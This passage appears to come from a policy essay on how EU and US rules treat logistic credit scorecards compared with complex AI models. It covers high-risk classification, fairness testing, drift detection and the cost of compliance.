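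On 19 May, after missing a February deadline, the European Commission opened a consultation on how to classify high-risk AI systems (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two steps. A system must first meet the definition of AI, for which the draft refers to the 2025 guidelines. After that, only its intended purpose matters. The chapter on credit scoring never mentions regression. As an example of a high-risk system, it describes one that turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a number to support a consumer credit decision, which is what a scorecard does.

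Human supervision would not take a scorecard out of the high-risk class, because the European Commission treats supervision as a duty for systems in that class. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, and scoring someone's finances is a standard case of profiling. The draft also excludes systems used only for fraud detection or pricing, and those used only for premium credit cards or travel loans.

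A logistic scorecard for ordinary consumer loans therefore faces either all of the high-risk duties or none, depending on a definition that reasonable readers interpret in opposite ways. Neither set of guidelines is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also rule out any automatic list of techniques that fall inside or outside the definition, so clearer wording on regression might still leave some cases undecided.

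According to the May draft, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before 2 August 2026 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Lenders often refit a scorecard to newer loans, which changes its points but keeps its inputs and bands. The draft does not explain whether this would count as a significant change.

The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) amended the AI Act in July. It postponed the duties for credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. By October only one of them had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its author keeps up to date. The Omnibus also changed the article that defines high-risk systems, but the new paragraphs concern product safety and do not exempt regression.

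Excluding simple models from the Act to reduce their regulation could make it harder for lenders to measure the models' effects on ethnic groups. The Omnibus lets companies process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Companies must show that other data would not suffice, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete it afterwards. This permission covers AI systems and models, so a lender whose scorecard was not AI would need another legal ground to run the same test.

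### Complexity and money in American guidance

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators on 17 April, applies to both traditional statistical models and AI, except generative and agentic systems. American supervisors therefore don't need to decide whether a scorecard is AI. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. Although a spreadsheet can add up a scorecard's points, a statistical method produced them, so the guidance should still apply.

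The regulators divide a model's risk into inherent risk and materiality. Inherent risk rises with complexity, and also depends on the model's assumptions, the quality of its inputs and gaps in its data. Materiality depends on how much business the model affects and what the bank uses it for. Suppose a bank runs its whole credit card business on one scorecard and uses a neural network to choose which customers receive a newsletter. The scorecard is simpler but far more material, and the Federal Reserve expects more rigorous oversight of more material models.

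A scorecard's inherent risk isn't always low either. The loan officer asked about jobs but never recorded the answers, which left a serious gap in the data, and the scorecard mispredicted missed payments despite its simple formula.

This approach is better than a yes-or-no test of a model's form, but it covers only part of what an overseer might want to know. The regulators define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". In the earlier example of thin credit files, the lender refused far more of group B's good payers than of group A's. But the borrowers it approved defaulted at the expected rate, so a reviewer looking for losses would find little wrong. The lender missed out on some profitable customers, but most of the harm fell on the applicants it refused.

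The guidance also has limited force. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists that guidance, along with an appendix on safety, soundness and compliance, among the documents that the new guidance replaces. The regulators also plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, so official attention is moving to newer models.

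Three months later, the CFPB's new Regulation B dropped disparate-impact liability, and two lawsuits are challenging the change. The rule applies to every kind of model, so a lender gets no extra protection by choosing a scorecard.

Some protections remain. A change to a credit regulation does not undo the Supreme Court's decision on housing, so a mortgage lender can still face a disparate impact claim over its scorecard. States can enforce their own laws, and Massachusetts's settlement with the student lender Earnest shows that a state may act against a lender over a variable's effects. The credit statute still entitles refused applicants to a notice of the main reasons for the decision. These notices help an applicant find errors in her file, but they do not show how often the lender refuses other people like her.

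### The argument for lighter oversight

The case for treating scorecards more lightly, in the form closest to the central bank's 2026 opinion, has five steps:

1. Anyone with the formula can see everything a scorecard does.
2. Someone who can see this can also tell how it will affect people.
3. The strict rules exist because of models that nobody can see into.
4. Bank supervisors already watch scorecards closely.
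5. Extra rules would therefore add costs without reducing risk.

Seeing the whole formula is an advantage, but it isn't possible with every regression. Generalised linear models can have any number of parameters, and collinearity can make those parameters unstable, as it did in the spring and autumn scorecards. The European Central Bank's description of these models as having "a limited and stable set of parameters" therefore doesn't always hold.

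A scorecard's inputs may also include a credit bureau score whose formula is secret. The central bank would still require a full assessment when a regression is part of a more complex AI system, but it does not explain whether using a bureau score makes the lender's scorecard part of such a system.

Knowing the formula does not reveal its effects on people, which also depend on who applies. The central bank partly concedes this when it argues that "well-established statistical tools" can assess how the parameters influence outcomes. They can, and this makes a scorecard easier to test, but a lender that uses those tools to compare groups is already doing the work that step 2 is supposed to excuse it from. A lender also cannot count on its staff to spot trouble by reading the formula. In experiments, seeing a model's formula sometimes made people less likely to correct its mistakes.

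The claim about what the rules are for has some support. The Act's definition is meant to separate AI from simpler traditional software, and several of the high-risk duties, such as giving users enough information to understand a system's output, matter most when the system is opaque. However, the European Commission put credit scoring on the high-risk list because a score often decides whether someone can get a loan, a home or a phone contract, and because it may discriminate. Both risks exist however simple the model is. The duty to use suitable data applies just as much to a regression, because data with no record of how refused applicants would have repaid can produce misleading results with any method.

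The Act excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by people. It would therefore not cover a table of points that a credit officer invented, though it might cover the same points if a lender estimated them from data. Invented points can be just as unfair, so other laws have to cover them.

The step about existing supervision is the weakest, and the best evidence against it comes from the central bank itself. Elsewhere in the same opinion, the bank explains that banking supervisors and the authorities that enforce the AI Act have different mandates, and that banking supervisors generally "will not or cannot" pursue breaches of the Act. It had said even more clearly in 2021 that banking supervisors look after the safety and soundness of banks, while the other authorities protect people whom an AI system might harm. Close attention from banking supervisors is therefore good evidence that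 a scorecard predicts losses well, but little evidence about whom the bank wrongly refuses.

Some scorecards also come from non-banks, including credit bureaus such as SCHUFA. Other laws do apply to them. The Finnish applicant won under equality law years before the AI Act existed, but his case was easier because the lender openly scored protected attributes.

The central bank's 2021 opinion proposed the exemption for regression, but it also endorsed the principle of "same activity, same risks, same supervision" as a reason for treating technologies alike. These positions are compatible only if scorecards carry less risk than other models. Scorecards do carry less risk of an unexplained decision. The evidence only partly supports the claim that they carry less risk to groups, since flexible models more often had the larger disparity but a regression can have a large one too.

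### Five jobs for an overseer

Whether a readable model needs less oversight depends on the job the overseer is doing.

| Job | Scorecard | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Check the formula | Read every row and recalculate some scores | Test chosen cases, since nobody can read the whole |
| Give reasons for a refusal | Take them from the points | Estimate them with a separate method that can be wrong |
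| Measure outcomes by group | Compare decisions, using data on group membership | The same |
| Search for a fairer model | Search the weights directly, sometimes with proof that no linear model does better | Train and compare many versions |
| Watch for drift | Track applicants and repayment, then trace changes in scores to rows | Track applicants and repayment, with no rows to trace |

A scorecard's formula takes much less work to check than a neural network's. A reviewer can confirm in an afternoon that no row of the scorecard uses sex and that the software adds the points correctly. It is just as easy to confirm that a neural network's inputs leave out sex, but the reviewer cannot inspect every combination of the remaining inputs. Thirty yes-or-no inputs allow more than a billion combinations, while a scorecard with the same inputs needs only thirty numbers to determine the score for every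 combination.

Reasons for a decision are also easier to give with a scorecard, because anyone can repeat the calculation once the lender has chosen a comparison group. A lender that uses a neural network has to rely on an approximation, and it would be reasonable to ask for evidence that the approximation is accurate before the lender uses it in a letter to an applicant.

Measuring outcomes takes the same work for a simple model as for a complex one, because the overseer counts decisions and does not need to know how the model reached them. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 54% of group B. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, an overseer needs about 1,060 applicants from each group, however the lender makes its decisions. Finding out which group each applicant belongs to is also equally hard for both models.

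A readable model also makes it easier to search for fairer alternatives, but the search is still necessary because the fairer model may be of a different kind or use a new input, such as rent payments.

A readable formula can be most falsely reassuring under drift, because its points stay the same from year to year while the applicants change. In the coastal branch example, applicants need both a clean payment record (40 points) and an account older than five years (30 points). Suppose group B makes up 20% of the branch's applicants. Over the year, payment records don't change, but more of group B's applicants are recent arrivals with young accounts, while group A's accounts get older. As before, the two inputs are independent within each group.

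| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Older account, group A | 75% | 82% |
| Older account, group B | 72% | 45% |
| Older account, everyone | 74% | 74% |
| Average score, everyone | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Approved, everyone | 59% | 59% |
| Approved, group A | 60% | 65% |
| Approved, group B | 54% | 34% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Lenders often check for drift with the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each band at two dates. Here the index would be zero for both inputs, because the changes in the two groups cancel out. Lenders would not notice the drift from the average score or the overall approval rate either. They would have to count approvals separately for each group to see that group B's approval rate has fallen by more than a third. A network trained on the same inputs could drift in the same way, and lenders could detect it with the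 same count.

Once the lender has found such a change, the scorecard makes it easier to explain. Group B's average score fell by 8.1 points, all from the row for older accounts (30 × 0.27). An analyst could find the cause in minutes, whereas with a network she would have to test several possibilities.

### Cost and proportion

Critics of the banks usually give the objection about cost too little weight. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If the full set of duties cost 300,000 euros a year, it would add 100 euros to each loan for a lender making 3,000 loans a year, and 1 euro for a lender making 300,000. Small lenders would pass this cost on to borrowers or stop lending, and their customers might not find credit elsewhere.

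Large banks also use models of default to calculate how much capital to hold, and the European Central Bank points out that EU law requires those models to play an essential part in approving loans. The AI Act leaves capital models out of the high-risk class but puts credit scoring in it. Two authorities could therefore examine closely linked models at different times and give conflicting instructions. The central bank wants the authorities to share information but accepts that this would not completely prevent such conflicts.

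Lighter rules for readable models could also encourage lenders to choose them. If the same rules apply to neural networks, a small gain in accuracy may make a neural network attractive, and applicants would lose the clear reasons that a scorecard can provide. But an exemption based on a model's form has to be hard to exploit, because a lender could use a neural network's prediction as one input to a logistic regression and call the result a regression. The Commission's draft guards against this by treating AI components that work together as a single system.

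These are good arguments for reducing some duties, but not for a complete exemption. Checking a scorecard's formula and giving reasons already cost little, so excusing a lender from proving that it can do both would save little money and add little risk. Most of the remaining cost comes from collecting data, measuring outcomes by group and searching for alternatives. Dropping those duties would save significant money, but reading the scorecard's points cannot replace that work.

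It makes more sense to vary that work with the number of people a model affects. American guidance already does something similar for financial risk, and the European Parliament and Council have gone part of the way by allowing smaller companies simpler documentation and quality systems in proportion to their size. A lender with 300 applicants a year has too few to detect a six-point gap between groups, so its own annual test would be mostly wasted. When many small lenders rely on the same bureau score, the bureau could run the test once on its own records and give them all the results. Each lender would then need to check only what it had added, such as its cut-off and any automatic refusals.
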